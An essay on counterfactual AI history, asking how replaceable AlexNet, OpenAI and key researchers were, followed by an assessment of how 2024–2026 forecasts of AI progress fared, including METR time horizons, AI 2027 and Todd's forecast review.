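The conditions that allowed Sarajevo to lead to a European war lined up for perhaps two years and might then have passed. The ingredients of AlexNet, by contrast, mostly stayed available once they had arrived, so nobody had to combine them in any particular year. Backpropagation had been well known since 1986, and CUDA had been available since 2007 and ImageNet since 2009. An accident to the Toronto team could have lengthened the three-year gap between ImageNet and AlexNet, but the next team would still have had the same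 ingredients.

Losing an ingredient could have caused a longer delay. Krizhevsky and colleagues call ImageNet the "essential missing ingredient", and the next alternative they mention, LabelMe, had only hundreds of thousands of images. If Li had followed her mentor's advice, vision researchers might have waited several more years for a dataset large enough to convince them. Progress in speech would probably have continued, and training compute had already begun to grow faster around 2010, so the delay to AI as a whole would have been smaller.

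Karpathy's question is also only about speeding up progress. Hooker compares breakthroughs to the happy families in Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*, which need many things to go right and can be made unhappy by a single problem. AlexNet could have come ten years earlier only with better chips, more data and better software together, but losing any one of these without a replacement would have delayed it.

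### Would somebody else have done it?

Hinton has said he regrets his life's work and consoles himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (Fortune, 2023). Sociologists have tested this excuse by looking for simultaneous inventions. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, the telephone and natural selection. They argued that once a society has the necessary knowledge and a need for an invention, somebody will probably make it. Robert Merton, who later studied 264 such cases, thought lists like these were too short because scientists often drop a project when they learn that a rival has finished first.

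Merton's figures allow a rough estimate of how often a substitute is available. He counted 179 discoveries with two discoverers and 51 with three. Suppose that people make discoveries independently and at random, and that each discovery has the same average number of discoverers, m. The ratio of triple to double discoveries should then be m/3, which makes m about 0.85. If we remove one discoverer, the chance that at least one other person makes the same discovery is:

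1 − e^(−m) ≈ 57%

By this estimate, Hinton's excuse would be true a little more than half the time. But the model is too simple, since it predicts 11 discoveries with four discoverers, whereas Merton found 17. Some discoveries evidently had many more potential discoverers than others. The use of deep networks in vision probably had many, since a Swiss group was already winning contests with them.

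But "somebody else" may take a long time. The discoveries came within a year of each other in only about a fifth of Merton's cases, and in about a third they were ten or more years apart. Historians of science still count a discovery that two people made twelve years apart as a multiple, but twelve years is a very large error in a forecast. Lists of multiples also depend on how broadly their compilers describe a discovery, and they leave out anything that nobody has discovered yet.

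Backpropagation was invented more than once. Hooker lists versions from 1963 and 1976, before the one that Hinton and his colleagues made popular. Having several inventors did not bring useful deep networks any sooner, because computers were too slow for any of the versions. When several people invent something independently, a forecast of its arrival doesn't depend on any one of them, but it can still be wrong if another requirement, such as fast enough computers, is missing.

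The field might also have developed differently depending on which result took AlexNet's place. The Swiss group's networks closely resembled AlexNet, so a win for them would have changed little except who got the credit. Google's 2012 project trained on unlabeled frames from YouTube videos, using a large cluster of ordinary processors. If that project had been what convinced researchers, they might have put more effort into learning without labels, and universities might have fallen behind large companies several years earlier.

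### The hardware lottery

Hooker's main argument is that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Hooker calls this winning the hardware lottery. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI researchers wrote explicit rules for reasoning. This approach suited Lisp and Prolog, the programming languages they all learned, and several of the special computers that companies built for AI. Neural networks suited neither the languages nor the computers, and Hooker blames this for much of their long delay.

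She expects the problem to get worse as chips become more specialised. Developing a new chip takes two to three years and costs $30 million to $80 million, and the investment pays off only if customers will use the chip for more than three years. Manufacturers therefore design for methods that are already popular, a form of lock-in. She gives the capsule network, which was designed to recognise objects from unfamiliar angles, as an example of a method likely to lose out. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the chips that most AI researchers use.

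*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to language models. Nearly all of them are Transformers, a design Google introduced in 2017, and chipmakers now optimise their products for it. The paper warns that this could lead developers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in steps instead of writing it word by word. However, *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also influence hardware. By writing software for a new kind of chip before it is widely available, they help create a market for it.

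Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Capsule networks may have failed because of the chips or because they were not very good. The success of neural networks shows that at least one excellent idea was out of favor for decades, but we can't infer from it how many others still are.

The hardware lottery makes the design of future AI systems harder to predict, because the winning method may depend on what chipmakers happened to build for other customers. But if ideas succeed only once suitable chips exist, progress in chips becomes a better guide to timing. A forecaster in 1995 who knew nothing about neural networks could still have reasoned that some method would make good use of a million times more computation.

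That reasoning works best if many methods can use the same chips about equally well, and the evidence for this is mixed. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a 2022 essay with later annotations, reports that networks much simpler than Transformers do surprisingly well in research but remain clearly inferior. It also notes that diffusion models took over image generation within about two years, although nobody had predicted them. Even people who correctly expected rapid progress could not predict which design would produce it.

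### The bet on scale

Sutskever took part in two famous gambles, AlexNet and OpenAI. He persuaded Krizhevsky to try ImageNet because he believed neural networks would keep improving as they learned from more data. He later left Google to help found OpenAI, a choice he describes to Haikara in *This U of T alum is leading AI research* as "an extremely difficult decision."

In May 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times larger than its predecessor. According to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, many researchers thought this was an absurd waste of computation. Within two years Google, DeepMind and Facebook had built their own large language models, and people were calling the result obvious.

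How much later would this have happened without OpenAI? Some people also ask about those who inspired it and DeepMind, particularly Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Their warnings about superhuman AI spread the idea that somebody could build it, and Yudkowsky helped to introduce founders to investors. Participants in online discussions about AI safety have published guesses, which answer several different questions:

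| What is missing from history | What comes later | Guessed delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's release of ChatGPT | A similar public product from Google or another company | About 6 months |
| Yudkowsky, Bostrom and anyone like them | The level of AI reached by 2025 | 6 months to 1 year |
| OpenAI's bets on larger models and on training with human feedback | AI comparable to ChatGPT | 3 to 7 years |
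| The safety community's influence on the leading laboratories | Advanced AI | Less than 4 years, or about 5 |

None of these estimates comes from a model or a dataset. The person who guessed three to seven years called it eyeballing and asked for better estimates. Another participant gave a 3% chance that the safety community had brought advanced AI forward by more than a decade, but didn't explain the figure.

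Other companies followed GPT-3 quickly, but they had seen it work, so their speed shows how long copying takes. It is weaker evidence than it looks about how long they would have waited without an example. The six-month guess has the best support, since Google already had a very capable language model, PaLM, by the time OpenAI released ChatGPT. But that guess covers only the release of a product, and Google might not have trained PaLM when it did without GPT-3.

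Much of the disagreement is about whether progress depended on cheaper computation or on somebody taking the idea seriously. Suppose that without OpenAI nobody would have spent more than a tenth of what GPT-3 cost on a language model. If the price of computation halved every two and a half years and nothing else improved, a model like GPT-3 would have come within that budget after 8.3 years. If better algorithms also cut the necessary computation threefold each year, it would have taken only 1.7 years. The one-tenth figure is arbitrary, but the example shows how sensible people can reach such different answers. They should expect a short delay if they think algorithms would have improved just as fast without OpenAI, and a long one if they think OpenAI's success attracted the researchers who improved them.

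### A quieter history

An accident can change what kind of AI companies build as well as when they build it. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* calls ChatGPT's success a "Sputnik moment" that nobody inside or outside OpenAI had predicted. Google responded by merging its two AI laboratories and ordering DeepMind to concentrate on a competing language model. This ended work on a successor to Gato, a single system that could play games, control a robot and hold a conversation.

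One piece of fiction imagines a history with no prominent warnings about superhuman AI, and no DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Researchers still build AlexNet, and engineers still invent the Transformer while working on translation. But Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese companies lead the field, and they treat language models as a dull, profitable part of their cloud services. The public hardly notices until 2025. Companies pay for larger models from their own profits and use the best ones internally, so outsiders don't see how quickly the models are improving. Nobody works on AI safety as such. Engineers fix each failure as it comes up, and salespeople promise "variance control". By the time companies discover the benefits of scale, they have much better chips than the real OpenAI had in 2020. By 2028 they have mostly caught up with the pace that the AI Futures Project forecast in its AI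 2027 scenario.

The story's author says it is not evidence. He wrote it to challenge the assumption that a world without OpenAI would be like ours but a few years behind, with more time to prepare.

One critic replied that the two worlds would be much more similar, because science fiction, the Turing test and the computer that beat the world chess champion had already made thinking machines a familiar idea, and ambitious engineers would have tried to build them anyway. The author answered that people who say this treat technology as predetermined, and pointed to solar power, which companies and governments largely neglected for a couple of decades although it was available. Another reader suggested that a company selling AI companions might have rediscovered large language models and caused a public scandal, which would have drawn attention to safety in a different way.

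After a three-year delay, better hardware alone would save a late starter only about half a year, because effective compute grows mainly through rising investment and better algorithms. To catch up fully, companies would also have to raise spending or improve algorithms faster than they did in reality. Large companies could probably raise spending faster, since they could afford to increase a small research budget a hundredfold in one step. That would shorten the time between the first impressive language models and much more capable systems.

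This interval may matter more for safety than the date of either event. Some people argue that researchers learned little about making AI safe until they had language models to study. If so, OpenAI may have brought advanced AI closer and still left more useful time to prepare for it. Others would rather have had the extra years. The two groups could agree on every date in both histories and still disagree, because the answer depends on what researchers would have done with the time.

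### The trouble with counterfactual history

Nobody can rerun the years around 2012 as Lenski reran the evolution of his bacteria. Researchers have repeated only one part of the AlexNet story, the network's training. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that in every run, the first layer divided its work between the two chips in the same way, with units on one chip responding mostly to colour and units on the other mostly ignoring it. The random starting values could affect only which chip took which role.

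For everything else we rely on judgement, which hindsight distorts. GPT-3 went from seeming absurd to seeming obvious in about two years, and people who remember it as obvious will underestimate how easily it might not have happened. Success can also make the sceptics look more foolish than they were. A reader of Understanding AI argues that the conventional wisdom about neural networks was right for decades, because the networks didn't work until somebody combined them with enough data and computation.

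Witnesses to this history have their own reasons to believe that a particular person or company was or wasn't replaceable. Hinton finds it comforting to think that he was. People who blame OpenAI for speeding up a dangerous technology have reason to think the company was not replaceable, and so do people who admire it for the same thing.

Li, Huang and Hinton all ignored discouraging advice and turned out to be right, and we know about their gambles because they succeeded. In the 1980s the makers of the Connection Machine, a computer with an unusual parallel design, also bet on new hardware for AI, but their company went bankrupt. To find out how much AI's progress depends on stubborn individuals, a historian would have to list the unfashionable projects of 2007, including the failures, and check whether anyone else was trying the same thing in each case.

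## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

A written forecast is better evidence than a memory of 2012 because its author can't adjust it after the event. Many forecasts from 2024 and 2025 can now be checked, and most of them underestimated how fast AI would improve.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Several of these forecasts concern METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) explains how METR measures it. METR collected 170 tasks in software and AI research, which range from a few seconds of human work, such as picking the shell script out of four files, to 30 hours. Skilled programmers and researchers spent more than 2,500 hours attempting the tasks, and METR used the average time of those who succeeded as each task's length. For 21 tasks that nobody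 had timed, METR estimated the length.

Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its results:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%. For an 80% success rate, tasks usually had to be four to six times shorter, so a model with a two-hour horizon at 50% might have a horizon of about 24 minutes at 80%. The gap can be much wider, as with Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

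The people METR timed were new to the code they worked on. In a small test on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A "two-hour" task might therefore take an experienced employee between 7 and 24 minutes. If every task length were overstated tenfold, AI would reach any given horizon almost two years later than the trend implies, at the growth rate measured up to 2025. The growth rate would stay the same. The researchers trust it more than they trust any single model's score, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon together and doesn't change the growth rate much.

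### Breaks in the trend

Between 2019 and 2025, the 50% time horizon rose from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to 110 minutes for its o3 model. It doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days, but results from 2024 and early 2025 models suggested a faster doubling time, nearer 143 days. On the long-run trend, AI would complete month-long tasks at a 50% success rate around mid-2029, whereas the faster trend pointed to 2027 or even late 2026.

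An earlier break in trend, when training compute began growing faster, took years to document. As Kwa and colleagues recount, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez reported in 2018 that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, and in 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues dated the start of the faster growth to about 2010. AlexNet came two years later, so it can't have started the faster growth, though its success may have helped sustain that growth.

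The 2018 figure was also too high to extrapolate. Doubling every 3.4 months means growing 11.5-fold a year, while the later estimate is four- to fivefold. Someone who extended the 2018 rate for six years would have predicted training runs almost 300 times too large.

METR based the faster time-horizon trend on only seven leading models, and its researchers said they had low confidence in it. If each model typically lands half a doubling above or below the trend, and seven models are released at even intervals over 15 months, a rough calculation gives the growth rate a standard error of about 0.45 doublings a year. The old trend was 1.8 doublings a year and the new one 2.6, so the gap was less than twice the standard error and could have been due to chance. Another year of releases at the same pace would reduce the standard error to 0.2, making chance an unlikely explanation. But if the faster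 trend was real, a forecaster who waited for those releases before adopting it would have used the wrong trend for a year.

The time horizon at 80% was even more erratic. In April 2025, o3's was 22 minutes, assuming it was about a fifth of its 50% horizon. Eight months later Claude Opus 4.5 scored 27 minutes, so on this measure progress had nearly stopped. By April 2026 the best model had reached three hours, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). METR revised its test in between, which may account for some of the jump, but a plateau forecast made in December would have looked wrong by spring.

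It is just as hard to tell an exponential curve from an S-curve, which levels off as it approaches a ceiling. An S-curve that has reached 10% of its ceiling is only 10% below the matching exponential. For a measure that doubles every seven months, that gap is about one month of progress, much less than the usual scatter between models. Twenty-two months later, the S-curve would be at half its ceiling and the exponential would be twice as high. Nearly every trend has a ceiling, but early data provide very little information about where it is.

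A long trend can also consist of several S-curves in a row. People who correctly point out that one source of progress is running out may still be wrong about the trend, because another source can take over. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025) that the scores of leading models rose quickly in 2025 largely without larger training runs. The gains came mostly from training models to reason through problems step by step. But the next method may not arrive before the gains from the last one fade.

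### Is growth speeding up again?

METR's investigation of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, suggests that progress has sped up again. METR reported a doubled pace for well-specified tasks compared with March 2024 to October 2025, which was already part of the faster trend. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR found that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the previous two.

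The estimate of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and has a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was less precise in its overall judgement and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was nevertheless confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This makes it harder to argue that capabilities can grow only as fast as compute does.

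The models that Anthropic had released would also fit a level shock, in which Claude Mythos was a single jump and the pace of progress was the same before and after it. METR could distinguish this from a growth shock better than outsiders could because it had data on unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* explains that this data raised Anthropic's earlier estimate of the acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9 and made a single jump much less plausible.

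Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises several weaknesses that METR listed in its own figure. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in real work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If it was a fifth below normal, the real speed-up would be about 1.5. In quick polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. The index could also understate the company-wide acceleration if AI takes over more research tasks.

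Three weeks earlier, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had found no significant overall acceleration of its AI research. The Russian news article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that DeepMind's index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since the start of April, compared with 0.091 before. Argon itself was above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power. DeepMind also questioned 12 senior managers and specialists.

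An increase from 0.091 to 0.118 is a speed-up of about 30%. DeepMind found that it was not statistically significant, but growth may still have accelerated, because about six months of data can't reliably distinguish a 30% acceleration from none. When models come out at a constant rate, halving the period makes the estimated growth rate almost three times as uncertain. A 30% increase is also at the bottom of the range that METR considered plausible for Anthropic, so the two companies' results may differ less than the headlines about them. Or Anthropic may really have accelerated more, since it used different methods and started from a different position.

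At the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said the company was progressing faster because AI was contributing to its own development, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). He may know about newer models than the October index covered, but he was also promoting them, so the index is the better evidence for now.

The total revenue of AI companies can grow faster each year even when no single company's growth speeds up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), Todd reports that the combined revenue of the leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If OpenAI grows 3.5-fold a year and Anthropic tenfold, their combined revenue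 grows about 4.2-fold a year when Anthropic has a tenth of it and 6.8-fold when Anthropic has half. A forecaster looking only at the total would mistake this shift in revenue shares for a break in the trend.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd reviewed the forecasts in October 2026, including his own. Some came from LEAP, a panel on which AI experts, superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and members of the public predict the same measures. The superforecasters and the public did worst on AI. The experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress. The heads of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly, since what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

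| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
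| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's FrontierMath forecast was higher than most, and his LiveCodeBench Pro forecast was well above the average for all three groups, so the typical errors on these tests were even larger than his. He expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and it nearly reached that score more than three years early.

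He was closer on time horizons, where his forecast of 6 hours by the end of 2026 seemed on track in October. Three of his five formal forecasts were within the ranges he gave, and the other two were much too slow. Only his revenue forecast, a median of $225 billion by the end of the year, could still prove too optimistic.

Todd was a participant and chose which forecasts to discuss, so his review is not a full audit of the panel. He also argues that advanced AI may come soon, and evidence of fast progress supports that case. But he reports his own failures in detail, and the outcomes are easy to check.

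Forecasters did much better on AI's wider effects. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large change in economic output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. But they were too cautious about when AI would acquire particular abilities, an error that someone who judged their forecasts only by employment figures would have missed.

### Thirty years early in mathematics

The largest error concerned mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions for which a foundation offers $1 million each. Their median estimate was about 2054.

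Todd writes that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, although formally validating the result could take several years. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. The survey's median forecast was a wait of about 30 years. If the September result holds, the actual wait was less than two.

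Researchers could give a median of 2054 and still think an early success was possible. If the chance were the same every year, a median wait of 30 years would imply about a 4% chance of success by September 2026. Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having a new idea. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the result. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

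A single event given a 4% chance would not discredit a forecasting method. But the survey's respondents knew the field well and were still off by decades on a question that AI seems to have settled within two years. Results on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, as well as revenue, also exceeded expectations, so one lucky proof is unlikely to explain the forecasting errors.

### Grading AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made dozens of checkable predictions. It depicts AI taking over all coding early in 2027 and becoming superhuman at everything by the end of that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared it with events using a measure that amounts to:

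pace of progress = time the scenario allowed ÷ time it really took

A pace of 1 means events kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means they took twice as long. For example, the scenario had the leading AI company worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, about a third of the predicted pace.

Progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, averaged over categories of prediction. The mean over individual predictions is 75% and the median is 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo consider these less informative. In July 2026 they raised the main estimate to about 75% after more results came in, and by August the project put it at 70 to 90%.

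The results behind the single figure were very uneven. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Actual revenue was slightly higher than in the scenario in 2025 and much higher later. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

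The grade for time horizons at 80% success depends on which prediction is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the published graph, which contained an error. AI's effect on the speed of software research was also below the forecast, mainly because the forecasters have since lowered their estimate of that effect in early 2025. A year later, forecasters of Anthropic's acceleration also misjudged the starting point.

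The start of 2027 was 21 months after the scenario's publication. At a constant 65% of the scenario's pace, the events it set for then would come after 32 months, in late 2027, and its final stage would end in mid-2029. At a constant 75%, the corresponding dates are August 2027 and the end of 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo gave later dates of mid-2028 to mid-2030 because they expected growth in compute and staff to slow down.

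Progress was thus slower than in AI 2027 but faster than most people had forecast. The scenario depicted the course its authors thought most likely, but their median forecasts were later, so progress was more likely than not to be slower than the scenario. Todd still counts it among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

### Why most errors ran the same way

Todd attributes many of his errors to using the wrong growth rate. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last or progress would return to its earlier pace, so he often chose a number halfway between the two. Progress stayed on the faster trend. He also gave too little weight to the possibility that it would speed up again.

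The forecasts of time horizons fit this explanation closely. The time horizon at 80% was 22 minutes in April 2025. If it doubled every seven months, as in the old trend, it would reach about 3 hours by the end of 2026, which is what most forecasters predicted. If it doubled every 143 days, the faster rate, it would reach about 7.5 hours. Most forecasters therefore appear to have extended the old trend, or one close to it.

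Todd also thinks he misread the scale of the tests. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. METR's formula explains this pattern. It gives the odds of success on a task of length t as (h ÷ t)^β, where h is the time horizon, so the odds grow by the same factor each time h doubles. A score that starts at 2% therefore rises slowly at first and then quickly, even though the underlying rate of progress hasn't changed.

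FrontierMath allows a rough test of how much this mattered. According to Bengio and colleagues, the best score rose from about 10% to about 25% between January and October 2025. Extending that rise in a straight line gives a forecast of 42% for September 2026. The odds of a correct answer tripled over the same period, from 1:9 to 1:3, and extending that trend gives 54%. The actual score was 94%. Using odds to correct for the scale would have removed less than a quarter of the error, so most of the surprise on this test came from faster progress.

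New methods explain part of that faster progress. When the first International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, reasoning models were new and their importance was unclear. Later that year, developers trained all the major general-purpose models to reason using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. This works best where a computer can check the answer, which helps explain why forecasts missed by the most in mathematics and programming. Forecasters could expect this kind of progress without foreseeing reinforcement learning, but they had to assume that something would keep the trend going. Todd made that assumption in March 2025, when he predicted that all four sources of progress he had identified would keep working until 2028, and so far they have.

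None of these explanations depends on an identifiable accident. The period included a war that cut off nearly a third of the world's helium, and AI still improved faster than forecast. If independent accidents had been the main cause of error, some forecasts should have underestimated progress and others overestimated it. All five forecasts in the table above underestimated it, which would have about a 3% chance of happening if each had been equally likely to miss in either direction.

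That calculation overstates the evidence, because the same few models produced most of the results. One shared surprise could have moved all five measures together. The discovery that reinforcement learning worked so well for reasoning may have been one, and nobody knows how long other laboratories would have taken to make it if the first had failed. If luck was involved, it affected the growth rate of the whole field, and a single event that changes that rate can make every forecast wrong.

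There were exceptions. In a survey about 2025, forecasters expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached only 81%. Lifland and Kokotajlo also estimated in February 2026 that no company had yet done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, a model from a year earlier. Forecasters who now extrapolate from the fastest recent growth rate could repeat the mistake of those who trusted the 2018 estimate of training compute.

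### Forecasting the kind of AI

Forecasts of what AI would be like have often failed because forecasters assumed that future systems would resemble existing ones. Erdil's (2025) essay for Epoch AI, *What AI can currently do is not the story*, collects several examples from economics.

In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne published an influential study of which jobs computers might take over. They reasoned that a computer's abilities ultimately depend on whether a programmer can write rules for every situation, which was true of most software at the time. Modern language models perform many tasks for which nobody has written rules, and their developers often don't understand how the models do it.

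After deep learning became dominant, a popular book called *Prediction Machines* presented AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap. This description suited its time, since most successful systems between 2012 and 2019 learned from labelled examples to predict a label or a number. Later models could write, draw and program. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could do in a table for Harvard Business Review. The table didn't mention answering questions, reading comprehension, generating images, programming or mathematics, the abilities that most interested people nine years later.

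Erdil thinks the economist Daron Acemoglu made the same mistake in 2024, when he estimated that AI would raise economic output by only about 0.7% over ten years. The estimate multiplies three numbers:

gain = share of tasks AI could do × share worth automating × cost saved on each

In "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.7% over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks AI could do (20%), the share of those worth automating (23%) and the average cost saving (15%). The first two figures come from studies of existing systems. If future AI could do 60% of tasks and 80% of those were worth automating, the same formula would give 7%. The calculation is therefore reasonable for slightly better versions of the language models of 2024, but it leaves out anything those models couldn't do at all. It can't count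 as a failed forecast yet, because the ten years run until 2034 and AI has had little effect on total output so far.

Erdil recommends basing forecasts on how hard a task is, using the human brain as a guide, rather than on what AI can already do. His most famous example is a forecast by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who estimated in 1999 that the brain performs about 10^16 operations a second and combined this with Moore's law to predict human-level AI in 2029. By contrast, the economist Robin Hanson asked experts in 2012 how far their fields had come in 20 years, extrapolated from their answers, and concluded that human-level AI was a century or more away.

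Kurzweil's date now looks far better than Hanson's. But it is one of many forecasts from the 1990s, and people remember it partly because it might come true. His method required no knowledge of Transformers, reinforcement learning or which companies would matter, so it could give a plausible date without describing how AI would develop.

Some forecasts of which tasks would be easier to automate have done well, though. A 2023 study concluded that tasks requiring scientific skills would be harder for language models to automate. In March 2025 Erdil argued that they would be easier, because evolution gave people highly efficient ways of seeing and moving but not of reasoning about science. The proofs of 2026 support him, although mathematics is the branch of science in which answers are easiest to check.

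Short-range descriptions have also held up. AI 2027 said that by mid-2025 companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants, that few people would use them, and that specialised coding agents would begin to change how programmers work. All of this was roughly right. But these predictions covered only the next few months and concerned products that companies were already building, whereas Frey and Osborne were trying to look ahead a decade or two.
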